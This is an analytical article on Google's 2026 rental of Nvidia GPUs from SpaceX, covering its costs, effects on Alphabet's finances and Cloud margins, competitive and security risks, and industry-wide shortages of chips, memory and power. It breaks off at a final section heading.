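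Google is therefore paying several times what it costs to own a GPU to avoid the wait for a new data center. SpaceX offers large clusters within three to five months, while Google's planning period is two to three years. xAI built the first 300 megawatts of Colossus 1 in 122 days and 200 megawatts of Colossus II in six months, partly by converting existing buildings.

What Google spends on the bridge depends mainly on how long its own replacement takes:

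| Months from June 2026 until Google's replacement opens | Months at SpaceX's full fee | Total rent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | $7.4 billion |
| 18 | 14 | $12.9 billion |
| 24 | 20 | $18.4 billion |
| 36 | 32 | $29.4 billion |

Google pays this rent on top of the cost of building its own replacement. If that takes 18 months, the rent will exceed the replacement's $11.5 billion cost. Paying that much to get capacity early makes sense only if the rented GPUs earn a lot of money in the meantime or keep customers who would otherwise leave and stay away for years.

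The rented GPUs might well earn Google enough to cover the rent. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated from a simulation that OpenAI and Anthropic could earn more than $100 billion a year per gigawatt by selling access to their models running on GB300s. This is about $24 per GPU-hour, twice what Google pays SpaceX. They named Microsoft, which can sell OpenAI's models, as the only other company able to earn as much, so they evidently didn't expect Google to. Google's introductory discount on Gemini 4 Argon lowered its revenue further. But Google could earn much less per GPU than Anthropic and still cover the rent.

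These numbers also lend some support to the allocation view. Google paid $11.46 for an hour of a modern GPU, so another hour was worth at least that much to it, whether for serving customers or for freeing its TPUs to do other work. Any TPUs it had promised to outsiders for much less per chip, after adjusting for speed, were worth more to Google by the summer of 2026 than it was charging for them.

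### Whether Alphabet was short of cash

Renting can also appeal to a company that can't afford to build. In the same month as the SpaceX deal, Alphabet announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, according to Gerut. Its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) was negative $5.9 billion in the second quarter and negative $9.1 billion in the third.

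The reason was capital expenditure, which had more than doubled in a year:

| Quarter | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $24.0 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $27.9 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $35.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $44.9 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $51.4 billion |

In the last of these quarters, Alphabet spent 21% more on property and equipment than its operations brought in. Rijo reports that it also borrowed $28.7 billion and sold another $12.4 billion of shares. In July, Alphabet raised its 2026 capital spending forecast from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, which leaves $63–73 billion for the fourth quarter. It expects to spend significantly more in 2027. Gerut gives $300 billion for that year, though it is unclear whose estimate this is.

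These are large sums even for Alphabet, but the SpaceX deal is small beside them. The $11.5 billion needed to build an equivalent data center is less than 6% of the 2026 forecast, and about 20 days of spending at the third-quarter rate. Alphabet held $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June. The June share sale alone raised enough to build more than seven such data centers.

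Alphabet's explanation for the higher forecast also suggests that money was not what limited its spending. Ashkenazi attributed the increase mainly to faster delivery of capacity, so Alphabet spent more when suppliers were ready sooner. If it had been at the limit of its budget, it would have cut something else. She also said Alphabet would keep investing as long as it saw attractive returns, paying first with cash from its operations, then with debt and finally with new shares.

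Cash may have been a minor advantage of renting. Building would have required most of the $11.5 billion before the data center earned anything, while SpaceX's full fee for the fourth quarter is $2.76 billion. The difference of $8.7 billion is nearly as large as the third quarter's negative free cash flow. But an executive who wanted the next few earnings reports to look good would have chosen to build, because renting reduces reported profit much more. With servers that last six years, depreciation on an equivalent data center would be about $340 million a quarter, or an eighth of the rent.

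Alphabet has also made much longer commitments elsewhere. Its October filing lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that have not started yet. Together they come to $1.05 trillion, slightly less than the $1.08 trillion total that Rijo gives. The purchases include chips, servers, electricity and video rights, so not all of this is for AI. Alphabet has separately guaranteed $98.5 billion of obligations related to other companies' data centers and power equipment.

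Google's minimum commitment to SpaceX is about half a percent of that trillion. Google was willing to sign large, long contracts, so it probably rented from SpaceX because it had already arranged the capacity it expected to need later but was short for the next year or so. The long commitments also give Google a reason to want an easy way out of the SpaceX deal, since it will have to pay for the new capacity whether or not it is still renting from SpaceX.

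### The effect on Cloud's profit margin

Despite Ashkenazi's warning of modest pressure from rented capacity, Google Cloud's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) rose from 35.6% in the second quarter to 36.2% in the third. According to Gerut, Melissa Otto of S&P Global noted that investors had feared the margin had already peaked.

The rise is weak evidence about the SpaceX deal's effect, because Google paid only a reduced fee before October and other changes could have hidden that effect. Haranas reports that Cloud was selling more TPU systems, and Alphabet does not disclose the margin on them. Ashkenazi also expected the cost of integrating Wiz, a security company Google had bought, to hold the margin down in 2026.

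Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue as $30.71 billion and its operating income as $11.12 billion. Three months at the full fee would cost $2.76 billion, or 9% of that revenue.

| What the rented GPUs earn in a quarter | Cloud revenue | Cloud operating income | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter as reported | $30.71 billion | $11.12 billion | 36.2% |
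| Nothing | $30.71 billion | $8.36 billion | 27.2% |
| Enough to cover the fee ($2.76 billion) | $33.47 billion | $11.12 billion | 33.2% |
| Cloud's average margin ($4.33 billion) | $35.04 billion | $12.69 billion | 36.2% |

If the rented GPUs brought in no revenue, Cloud's margin would fall by nine percentage points. If they brought in just enough to cover their cost, the margin would still fall by three points, because Cloud's revenue would rise but its profit would not. Google would have to bring in about $18 per GPU-hour to keep the margin unchanged.

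The table adds the whole fee to a quarter that already included part of it. If Google's reduced fee was close to its upper limit of $1.46 billion, the full fee would add only about $1.3 billion a quarter. The margin would then fall by about four points instead of nine, even if the GPUs brought in no additional revenue.

Ashkenazi's word "modest" fits a fall of three points or less better than a fall of nine. She presumably expected Google to use the rented GPUs for paying customers and earn back at least roughly what they cost. She also assigned the pressure to Google Cloud. Alphabet reports its shared AI research costs outside Cloud, and would probably have included the fee in those costs if the GPUs were mainly for training Gemini. This is some of the better evidence that Google rented the GPUs for the reason it gave, although she was talking about all of Google's rented capacity and didn't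 name SpaceX.

Alphabet's fourth-quarter results will be the first to include three months of the full fee. The effect on Cloud's margin may still be hard to see, because the fee would be only about 7.5% of Cloud's revenue if that revenue grows by $5.9 billion again, as it did between the second and third quarters. A margin close to 36% would suggest either that the rented GPUs are profitable or that the rest of Cloud has become more profitable. A fall of several points would be more informative, especially if Ashkenazi attributes it to rented capacity, because it would mean that Google is accepting a loss to get capacity sooner and relying on customers to stay long enough to make up for it.

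## What each side risks by dealing with a competitor

Besides paying rent, Google has to trust its work to SpaceX, which sells Grok, a rival to Gemini. SpaceX is renting scarce computing power to a company whose model Grok is supposed to beat. Both risks are smaller if the two models hardly compete.

### How far Gemini and Grok compete

Google and SpaceX both offer a chatbot for consumers, models for businesses, tools for programmers and AI services for the American government. Google's Gemini has far more users than SpaceX's Grok. In its prospectus, SpaceX counted 117 million people a month who used Grok's features, about a fifth of the 550 million on its platforms. Alphabet had already reported more than 650 million monthly users of the Gemini app in October 2025. Grok's figure includes people who use it inside X, so many may never have chosen it as their chatbot. By June, Grok's usage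 had dropped, according to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*.

Grok's revenue is also small. In May, Fortune (2026) reported an analyst's estimate that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, compared with more than $40 billion for Anthropic. SpaceX's third-quarter results are consistent with this estimate. Its AI segment took in about $2 billion that quarter, excluding advertising and Anthropic's rent, and that amount includes Google's reduced fee, rent from any other tenants, revenue from Cursor, and subscriptions to both X and Grok. By the analyst's estimate, Google's full fee of $11 billion a year is at least eleven times Grok's annual revenue.

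Google and SpaceX are most alike in the coding market, where both have been trying to catch up. Pichai admitted in July that Google had work to do there. SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion, mainly because xAI couldn't catch up with the leaders in coding on its own, Peers argued in *What SpaceX’s Cursor Deal Says About xAI*. Before the purchase, Cursor let programmers choose among models from several developers, including Google and Anthropic, so SpaceX was buying a company that depended partly on Grok's competitors.

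xAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million alongside Google and OpenAI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that SpaceX was in talks in July to rent data-center capacity to the Pentagon for running AI models. If that deal goes ahead, SpaceX could supply the computers even where the Pentagon prefers another company's model.

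Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* described SpaceX as the company many consider fourth in AI, behind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Google is therefore not renting from its most dangerous competitor, and it would probably have been more reluctant to pay $11 billion a year to OpenAI.

Musk has long been a rival of Google, and he helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he worried about Google's control of advanced AI. But both companies have described the deal in businesslike terms. Google called it a "short-term, timely agreement", and on SpaceX's August call its president, Gwynne Shotwell, listed Google and Anthropic among the "leading companies" whose needs SpaceX was expanding to meet. Musk's attitude to Anthropic changed more abruptly. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) reports that he called the company "evil" less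 than three months before renting it computing power. In August he praised its Claude 4.5 model as a milestone.

### What SpaceX could learn about Google's work

Google legally owns its models and data, but that doesn't stop SpaceX from seeing them. It is unclear how much of the machines' software SpaceX controls. Companies that rent whole clusters often install their own software and leave only the building, power and repairs to the landlord. If Google does this, SpaceX's staff would have no ordinary way to log in to the machines, though they would still have physical access to them.

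Google can encrypt its stored files and the traffic between data centers, and if it holds the keys, SpaceX can't read them. Data in use is harder to protect, because a GPU needs Gemini's parameters and the user's text in readable form to answer a request. Someone with enough control over the machine could copy both. The parameters are more valuable, because a competitor who had them could run the model without paying to train it.

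Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to prevent this. The processor reserves an area of memory that the machine's own operating software can't read, and encrypts data moving between the CPU and the GPU. Before sending anything secret, Google requests an attestation from the chips, which is a signed report of the software they are running. Google sends the key that unlocks the model if the report matches what it expects, and can withhold the key if the report shows that someone has changed the software.

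Nvidia has offered these features on its GPUs since the Hopper generation, but it described its Vera Rubin systems, announced in January 2026, as the first to extend them to a whole rack of CPUs and GPUs. SpaceX hasn't said which chips it supplied. If Google is renting older GB200 or GB300 racks, it may not have protection across the whole rack.

Confidential computing is also weakest against whoever houses the machines. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue read the traffic between server processors and their memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They recovered keys that the processors use to sign attestations. An attacker with those keys could vouch for a machine that had been tampered with. Chip makers generally don't promise to stop physical attacks like this one.

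| Information | Whether Google can hide it from SpaceX |
|---|---|
| Stored files and the content of network traffic | Yes, if Google holds the keys |
| Gemini's parameters and users' requests while the chips process them | Mostly, on chips with confidential computing, but not from every physical attack |
| The amount and timing of network traffic | Partly, by sending dummy traffic |
| Electricity use and how many machines are busy | No, except by wasting power |

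Stealing a model would be reckless for SpaceX, because its tenants would leave if they learned of the theft. Google and Anthropic together are due to pay it about $48 billion a year at December's rates. Google could limit the damage from a theft by running only its smaller or older models in Memphis, but there is no public evidence of whether it does.

SpaceX can learn about Google's workload without doing anything improper, because it supplies the electricity and can see how hard the chips are working. When chips are answering users' requests, their activity usually rises and falls with the working day. Demand for Claude, for example, seems to peak when Europe and America are both at work, according to *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026; a REIT is a company that owns property and rents it out). A large training run tends to continue day and night,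 with thousands of chips speeding up and pausing together. SpaceX can probably tell whether Google is training models or running them for users, and how fast its use is growing.

This information would be useful to a competitor but not very damaging, since SpaceX sees only a small part of Google's fleet and Alphabet publishes its token counts every quarter. It matters more in negotiations. If SpaceX can see that the machines Google rents are always busy, it knows that Google can't easily do without them. Musk has already made some use of what he knows as Google's supplier by telling the public in November that Google wanted more capacity. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reported that statement alongside Google's right to leave in 2027.

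### Power failures and notice to leave

Google also risks outages, a more ordinary danger than theft. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, and a site that opens so quickly may start running before all of its backup generators and spare power connections are ready. At $920 million a month, each day without the GPUs would waste about $30 million in rent unless the contract provides a refund. SpaceX's summary of the contract includes a lower fee if GPUs arrive late but no terms for later failures, which the full contract presumably covers.

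Google rented the GPUs because its other data centers were full. If it sent users' requests to those data centers during an outage at the rented site, some customers would get slower service or none. Outages would do less harm if Google used the site for research that could wait.

The power supply has also led to legal and political disputes. xAI installed dozens of gas turbines to power its Memphis site, and civil rights groups protested that they worsened the air in a predominantly Black neighborhood, Free Malaysia Today reported. Critics also objected that xAI had run turbines without permits. In July 2025 the county health department gave it a permit for 15. Colossus II gets power from turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, under a different regulator, and local and national groups have raised similar objections there.

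The consequences for Google depend on the remedy. A fine would cost SpaceX money without affecting the chips, and an order to install pollution controls might take a few turbines out of service at a time. An order to switch the turbines off would be much worse, because a GPU cluster can't run for long on batteries. No such order appears to have stopped Colossus so far. Even if the power never fails, Google has some reason to worry about its reputation, because it is now paying for computing that SpaceX's critics say pollutes their neighborhood.

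SpaceX says it wants more spare power and cooling in future. Musk told analysts in August that SpaceX aimed to have 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027, though he expected it to reach about 15. He expected it to have closer to 10 gigawatts of computing equipment than 5 by then. Spare power would make outages less likely for Google only if it were at the sites that house the chips Google rents.

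From 2027, Google also has to plan for the possibility that SpaceX ends the deal with 90 days' notice. That is probably enough time to move the software, because Google already serves Gemini on its own TPUs, but far too little to build a data center. If Google still had no spare capacity, it would have to take TPUs from training or turn customers away, the same choice it faced before the deal.

SpaceX is more likely to use its notice period to raise the price than to get the chips back. It added more capacity in each of the second and third quarters than Google rents, so it could probably meet Grok's needs with new equipment. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said in August that SpaceX was getting better terms with each agreement it signed. It had just signed another deal to sell capacity, worth $6.7 billion over six months from October, or about $1.1 billion a month. He didn't name the customer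 or say how many GPUs the deal covered, so the price per chip is unknown. If it is much higher than Google's, SpaceX will have a reason to ask Google for more.

One report suggests that Google may already be paying less than the contract's full fee. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a November 23 New York Times article that put Google's payments at roughly $800 million a month. At the contract's rate, that would pay for about 96,000 GPUs, or 87% of the agreed number. Google may have accepted a lower fee because SpaceX delivered fewer chips than it promised. The $800 million could also be a loose estimate, and 凤凰网's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same article, gives $920 million from SpaceX's filing.

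### What SpaceX gives up

Anthropic's experience shows how much rented computing power can help a competitor. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but got 80-fold growth, on an annualized basis, in the first quarter of 2026 (Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026)). Anthropic had to ration its service, and subscribers used up their allowances faster at busy times. It loosened its limits as soon as it announced the SpaceX deal, which removed one of the main reasons for frustrated customers to leave Claude.

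But few of those customers would have gone to Grok. If Grok earned less than $1 billion a year in the spring, doubling its sales by keeping rivals short of compute would have brought SpaceX less than a fortieth of what Google and Anthropic now pay in rent. OpenAI would probably have gained more from Anthropic's shortage than SpaceX would have.

The long-term harm to SpaceX is harder to estimate. Anthropic and Google can use the revenue from the rented chips to train better models, which makes it more expensive for Grok to catch up. Musk seems to think SpaceX can afford this. In May he wrote of the AI business, "I will never give up," and asked critics to judge xAI in three years, comparing it to SpaceX's early failures.

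SpaceX also depends on a few tenants. Anthropic alone provided more than a third of its third-quarter revenue. The other named customers include Reflection AI, a smaller American developer, according to ICT Business. SpaceX warned in its prospectus that renting to competitors could complicate its operations. It has since planned much larger investments, including $74 billion of data centers in Arizona and Texas that it announced in November, 凤凰网 reported. Covering that cost would take about 18 months of payments from Google and Anthropic at their December rates, but both can leave much sooner.

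Other companies are also starting to rent out their capacity. Meta was reportedly in talks in July to lease computing power to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years. That is about $420 million a month, roughly an eighth of what Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX, so Anthropic could not replace SpaceX with Meta alone. But a few offers of this size would give Anthropic more bargaining power.

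In May, Musk wrote of the capacity rented to Anthropic, "We might need it back at some point," but SpaceX has since planned to rent out more. When it announced the Anthropic deal, SpaceX planned to keep Colossus II for its own models. Less than a month later, its filings showed Anthropic at Colossus II as well. In August, an analyst asked how much of the coming capacity SpaceX would keep for training Grok, and Musk answered "maybe 10%".

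A smaller share can still be a lot of compute. With 2 gigawatts, 10% would be 200 megawatts, slightly less than Google's rented GPUs may need. With nearly 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027, 10% would be almost 1 gigawatt, about as much as SpaceX's entire fleet in March 2026. The 10% also excludes the chips used to run Grok for its users. If SpaceX builds as quickly as it says, it can rent out most of its computers and still train much larger models than it does now.

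If construction falls behind, SpaceX will find it harder to choose between renting out computing power and using it for Grok. At the rate Google pays, SpaceX could earn about $9.6 billion a year from 200 megawatts, many times the spring estimate of Grok's revenue. Using that capacity for Grok makes sense only if SpaceX expects the model to earn far more later.

### Trading with competitors, or falling behind

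AI developers were renting computing power from their competitors before SpaceX entered the business. Reuters reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to use Google Cloud, although ChatGPT competes with Gemini and Google's search engine. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Google's TPUs. Fortune estimated that the large cloud companies earn margins of 30% or more on what AI developers pay them. Google can therefore profit when a customer chooses Claude over Gemini, and SpaceX can now profit from its competitors' sales in the same way.

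SpaceX also launches satellites for companies that compete with its Starlink internet service, and Musk said in August that it charges them "the same price we charge everyone". If SpaceX refused, it would lose that revenue and might not gain an advantage, because the rival could find another rocket or wait. The same reasoning applies to GPUs while other companies will pay so much for them.

SpaceX also sells rocket launches to competitors after meeting its own large needs. Of its 38 launches in the second quarter, 10 were for outside customers, SiliconANGLE reported. SpaceX used the other 28 itself, mostly for Starlink, a leader in its market. Its AI business is unusual by comparison, because SpaceX expects to use about a tenth of its compute to train a model that trails its tenants' models.

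Musk has provided the best evidence that leasing out computing power is a sign of weakness. According to 凤凰网, he told employees that SpaceX was behind Anthropic and OpenAI in AI development and would earn more by renting out computing power than by using all of it for its own products. In August he briefly renamed a chat group of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) also reports this. He may have been trying to shame the engineers into working harder, but he also shared figures showing that SpaceX was behind, and he had more reason to hide that from investors than to exaggerate it.

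Musk also required some of his engineers to justify their GPU use every week and warned that he might fire anyone who wasted GPU time. At Google's price, 1,000 GPUs rent for about $1.9 million a week. Faisal reports that Musk told staff to care more about how much each chip earned than about benchmark scores. Udinmwen adds that Musk has sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine, which generates images and video. Experiments that might improve a model in a year are hard to justify by earnings per chip, so renting may slow Grok's development even when there are enough chips.

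xAI was already losing ground before it had tenants to consider. More than 50 researchers and engineers left between February and late May, including some who worked on coding and on the systems for training new models. Musk had said in March that he was rebuilding the company from its foundations. The leases can't have caused most of those departures, since SpaceX signed the first one in May.

SpaceX is still competing with its own models, though. It released Grok 4.5 in July and said that use of its models, measured in tokens, tripled soon afterward. Musk promised Grok 5 by the end of the year, trained partly on 25 years of SpaceX's engineering data. SpaceX also spent $60 billion on Cursor, which gives Grok a way to reach programmers.

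Google's decision to rent is weak evidence about the quality of Gemini, because Google also rents computing power to its competitors and had more customers than it could serve. SpaceX had more computing power than customers. Alderson thought in June that the leases probably reflected a combination of a real shortage of compute, SpaceX's skill at building data centers and its coming stock-market listing. The November reports make Grok's weakness a fourth likely reason. If Grok had as many paying users as Claude, SpaceX would probably have needed most of these GPUs itself, and Google would have had to look elsewhere.

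## Whether AI computing power is scarce or unevenly held

Google's chances of renting 110,000 GPUs elsewhere depended on how much computing power other companies had to spare. In 2026 almost every large AI company said it had too little, yet SpaceX had enough to supply two of them. The industry may have had too few chips overall, or it may have had enough, with some companies holding more than they needed.

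### Who reported a shortage

In May 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, published *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips*, which lists what AI companies had said about their supply of chips. The table gives some of these statements.

| Date | Company | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2025 | Microsoft | Demand exceeded supply even as it added capacity |
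| November 6, 2025 | OpenAI | It limited customers' use and held back new features |
| January 28, 2026 | Meta | Its own teams' demand for compute grew faster than supply |
| February 5, 2026 | Amazon | It could grow faster with more supply |
| February 5, 2026 | xAI | It would take as many chips as suppliers could provide |
| March 26, 2026 | Anthropic | Subscribers would reach their limits faster at peak hours |

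Some of these statements are weaker evidence than they seem. Three months after Musk said xAI would take every chip it could get, SpaceX agreed to rent about 325,000 GPUs to Anthropic, and by July Meta was reportedly in talks to do the same on a smaller scale. Both companies may really have wanted more chips, but a company that wants more can still rent out those it has if a tenant offers more than the company would earn by using them itself.

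The limits OpenAI and Anthropic put on usage are harder to dismiss as evidence of a shortage, because they annoyed paying customers. Rental prices also point to a general shortage. CNAS found that an H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than several years earlier, although chips normally get cheaper as faster ones replace them. If the only problem had been that some companies bought too few chips, those with too many would have competed to rent them out and pushed prices down.

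OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power exists and who has it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Microsoft, another large cloud company, rented capacity for its own customers before Google did. It gets some of its compute from neoclouds and rents it out again, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Meta, which has no cloud business, has signed deals to rent from Google and the neocloud CoreWeave. Among other 2026 leases, Anthropic's expanded agreements with SpaceX were larger than Google's, and SpaceX's six-month deal with an unnamed customer was shorter.

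### Where the spare computing power was

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's top speed in 8-bit calculations by that of an Nvidia H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceX's AI business 615,000. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain, but SpaceX was probably using the least computing power of the five, and a few months later it began renting some to two of the others.

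Although SpaceX had little computing power compared with its rivals, it had a lot relative to its customers' demand. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, or about $7,600 for each H100-equivalent it used. The following spring, an analyst estimated Grok's revenue at less than $1 billion a year, or at most about $1,600 per H100-equivalent. Anthropic was therefore earning more than four times as much revenue from the same amount of compute, and could afford to pay SpaceX more for its chips than Grok was bringing in from them.

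SpaceX's results imply that Anthropic paid it about $5 billion in the third quarter, half of what Epoch estimates Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure. SpaceX's share of Anthropic's actual computing power was probably smaller, because its prices were high. Still, without SpaceX's surplus, Anthropic would have had to turn away many more customers or find another supplier at short notice.

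SpaceX's surplus was small compared with the industry's total computing power. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, so the world had about 20 million. SpaceX had 615,000, or 3% of that. Even if SpaceX had shut down Grok and rented out every chip, other companies would have gained less computing power than the world adds in two weeks at the 2026 rate.

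A larger supply might lie outside the leading AI laboratories. The five developers Epoch AI covers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the total. According to Epoch AI, much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), image and video generation, robotics and recommendation systems. Google and Meta, for example, earn a great deal from large AI systems that choose advertisements and posts. These chips are already in use, so the leading developers can get them only by outbidding whoever has them.

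Ownership has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But Google was the largest owner and still rented from SpaceX. Uneven ownership helps explain why SpaceX had GPUs to rent out, but a general shortage better explains why it could charge so much.

### How large the deal is

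Epoch's data also make it possible to put Google's 110,000 GPUs in proportion. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 GPUs, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). If SpaceX is supplying GPUs of this kind, as seems likely, then

H100-equivalents per GPU ≈ 0.40 × 20 million ÷ 3.4 million ≈ 2.4

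Google's rented GPUs ≈ 110,000 × 2.4 ≈ 260,000 H100-equivalents

| Compared with | Total in H100-equivalents | Google's rented GPUs as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's use, end of 2025 | 1.58 million | 16% |
| All of Google's compute, end of 2025 | 5 million | 5% |
| The world's AI compute, end of 2025 | 20 million | 1.3% |
| The world's AI compute, September 2026 | about 41 million | 0.6% |
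| TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026 | 2 million | 13% |

The September figure assumes that the world's supply kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the most recent rate Epoch has measured. If Google's own fleet grew as fast, the SpaceX GPUs added less than 3% to it by the time Google was paying the full fee. If SpaceX supplied older Hopper chips, all these shares would be less than half as large.

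Google agreed to pay $11 billion a year for a small addition to its computing power, presumably because it had already committed nearly all of its existing capacity. If so, adding a few percent to the total could greatly increase the capacity available to new customers. The deal is therefore stronger evidence that Google was using nearly all its capacity than that it had a large shortfall.

Broadcom, which works with Google on TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter (last row of the table). Epoch AI estimates their combined computing power at 2 million H100-equivalents, twice as much as in the second quarter. At that rate, Broadcom ships as much computing power every 12 days as Google rents from SpaceX in total. Some of these TPUs went to Google's customers, and chips can take weeks or months to come into use after delivery. But by the autumn, Google and its customers were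 receiving far more new computing power from TPUs than Google was getting from SpaceX.

### Why chip production is slow to grow

CNAS argues that the factories that make AI chips became the tightest limit on the industry in 2026. CNAS uses the shortage to argue against selling chips to China, so it has a reason to emphasize the problem, but chipmakers gave similar accounts.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Its production lines for Google's Ironwood TPUs and Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. By the end of that year, they were running near or above 100%, partly because TSMC had put off maintenance.

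In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said demand for its most advanced processes was about three times what it could produce. TSMC needs two to four years to build a factory. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the AI boom, so they had few new factories ready when demand rose. In April 2026, Wei said supply would not catch up with demand until 2027.

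The next step after wafers is advanced packaging, which joins the logic parts to memory in a single chip. Packaging capacity was the main limit in 2023, but TSMC has since greatly expanded it, and by 2026 SemiAnalysis called it "tight but easing". It could still hold back an individual company. Industry analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because Google couldn't get enough packaging.

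The cut of a million TPUs is about nine times the number of GPUs Google rented from SpaceX, and an Ironwood TPU does nearly as many calculations as one of the GPUs SpaceX probably supplied. Analysts may have expected more chips than Google ever planned to make, but CNAS also cites reports that Google missed its own production targets because it hadn't reserved enough capacity at TSMC. Those reports strengthen the argument that Google rented GPUs because it couldn't get more TPUs in time. SpaceX's chips were made with capacity that Nvidia had reserved, so Google could rent them despite its own shortage of capacity at TSMC.

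High-bandwidth memory is the third part of the chip supply chain, and its shortage may last the longest. Manufacturers stack memory chips so that the processor can read from them quickly. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of it. Each gigabyte uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less memory for phones and laptops. Prices of some ordinary memory rose more than 600% in 2025. SK Hynix's chief executive said the shortage could last until 2030.

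The four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production, according to Epoch AI. They could outbid phone makers and other industries for more logic wafers, but for memory and packaging they were mostly bidding against each other. The supply of wafers left to take from other industries was also shrinking. If the chip designers' use of logic wafers tripled every year, it would rise from 12% of the supply to 36% after one year and exceed the whole supply after two. Actual use grows more slowly because each new chip does more work, but TSMC also keeps some of its capacity for reliable customers such as Apple.

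### Power, equipment and buildings

Finished chips need a data center with enough electricity to run them. An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and cooling and other equipment roughly double that. The 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter therefore need about 1.6 gigawatts, nearly as much as all of SpaceX's data centers had at the end of September. Google and its TPU customers would have to open that much new capacity every three months to keep up with deliveries.

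Electricity was the most common limit on new AI data centers in 2024 and 2025. Microsoft still called it its main concern in late 2025, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that the bottleneck was once again chips. The two limits are connected because companies that expect to be short of power order fewer chips. Chipmakers then have less reason to expand, and the industry is short of chips when the power arrives.

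Connecting a large data center to the grid often takes several years, because the utility may have to build new lines and substations. The substations need large transformers, which manufacturers build to order and may take two years or more to deliver. A company can avoid some of the wait by generating electricity from gas at the site. The largest gas turbines also have long waiting lists, but smaller ones are easier to buy or rent. Constructing the data center is faster than connecting it to the grid, especially if a suitable building already exists.

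| What a data center needs | Supply in 2026 | Typical time to add much more |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | Production lines near or above full capacity | Two to four years for a new factory |
| High-bandwidth memory | Severe shortage | Several years |
| Advanced packaging | Tight but easing | Less than for wafers or memory |
| Grid connection and transformers | Varies by region | Often several years |
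| Gas turbines at the site | Small ones easier to get than large ones | Months for small ones, years for large ones |
| Buildings | Rarely the main limit | About four months for Colossus 1, usually a year or more for a new site |

SpaceX grew from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in the year to June 2026, mainly by avoiding the slow steps it could control. It converted existing buildings and ran gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. It also bought its chips from Nvidia, which accounted for more than 66% of the world's AI compute and so had the most chips to sell. One gigawatt supports roughly 480,000 GB300 GPUs, about a seventh of all the GB200s and GB300s Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, so SpaceX evidently had no trouble getting a large share.

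OpenAI's computing capacity grew about as fast, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to Epoch AI, though it rented nearly all of it from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. In June 2026, SpaceX owned a lot of new capacity and hadn't promised all of it to someone else, which was more unusual than how fast it had built. Microsoft and Oracle were also building quickly, but for customers who had signed up in advance.

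SpaceX may find its next expansion harder. Its skill at finding power was most valuable when power was the main limit, but it has to wait for chips like everyone else. Musk seems to have expected this, since he said in January that his choice was to "hit the chip wall or make a fab" (a chip factory). His August forecast implies at least 7.5 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Reaching that would take about 2.8 million more GB300 GPUs, compared with the 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s that Nvidia had sold to all its customers by the end of 2025. Newer chips draw more power, so SpaceX would need fewer of them, but it would still need a very large share of Nvidia's output.

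### How a shortage lasts while supply grows

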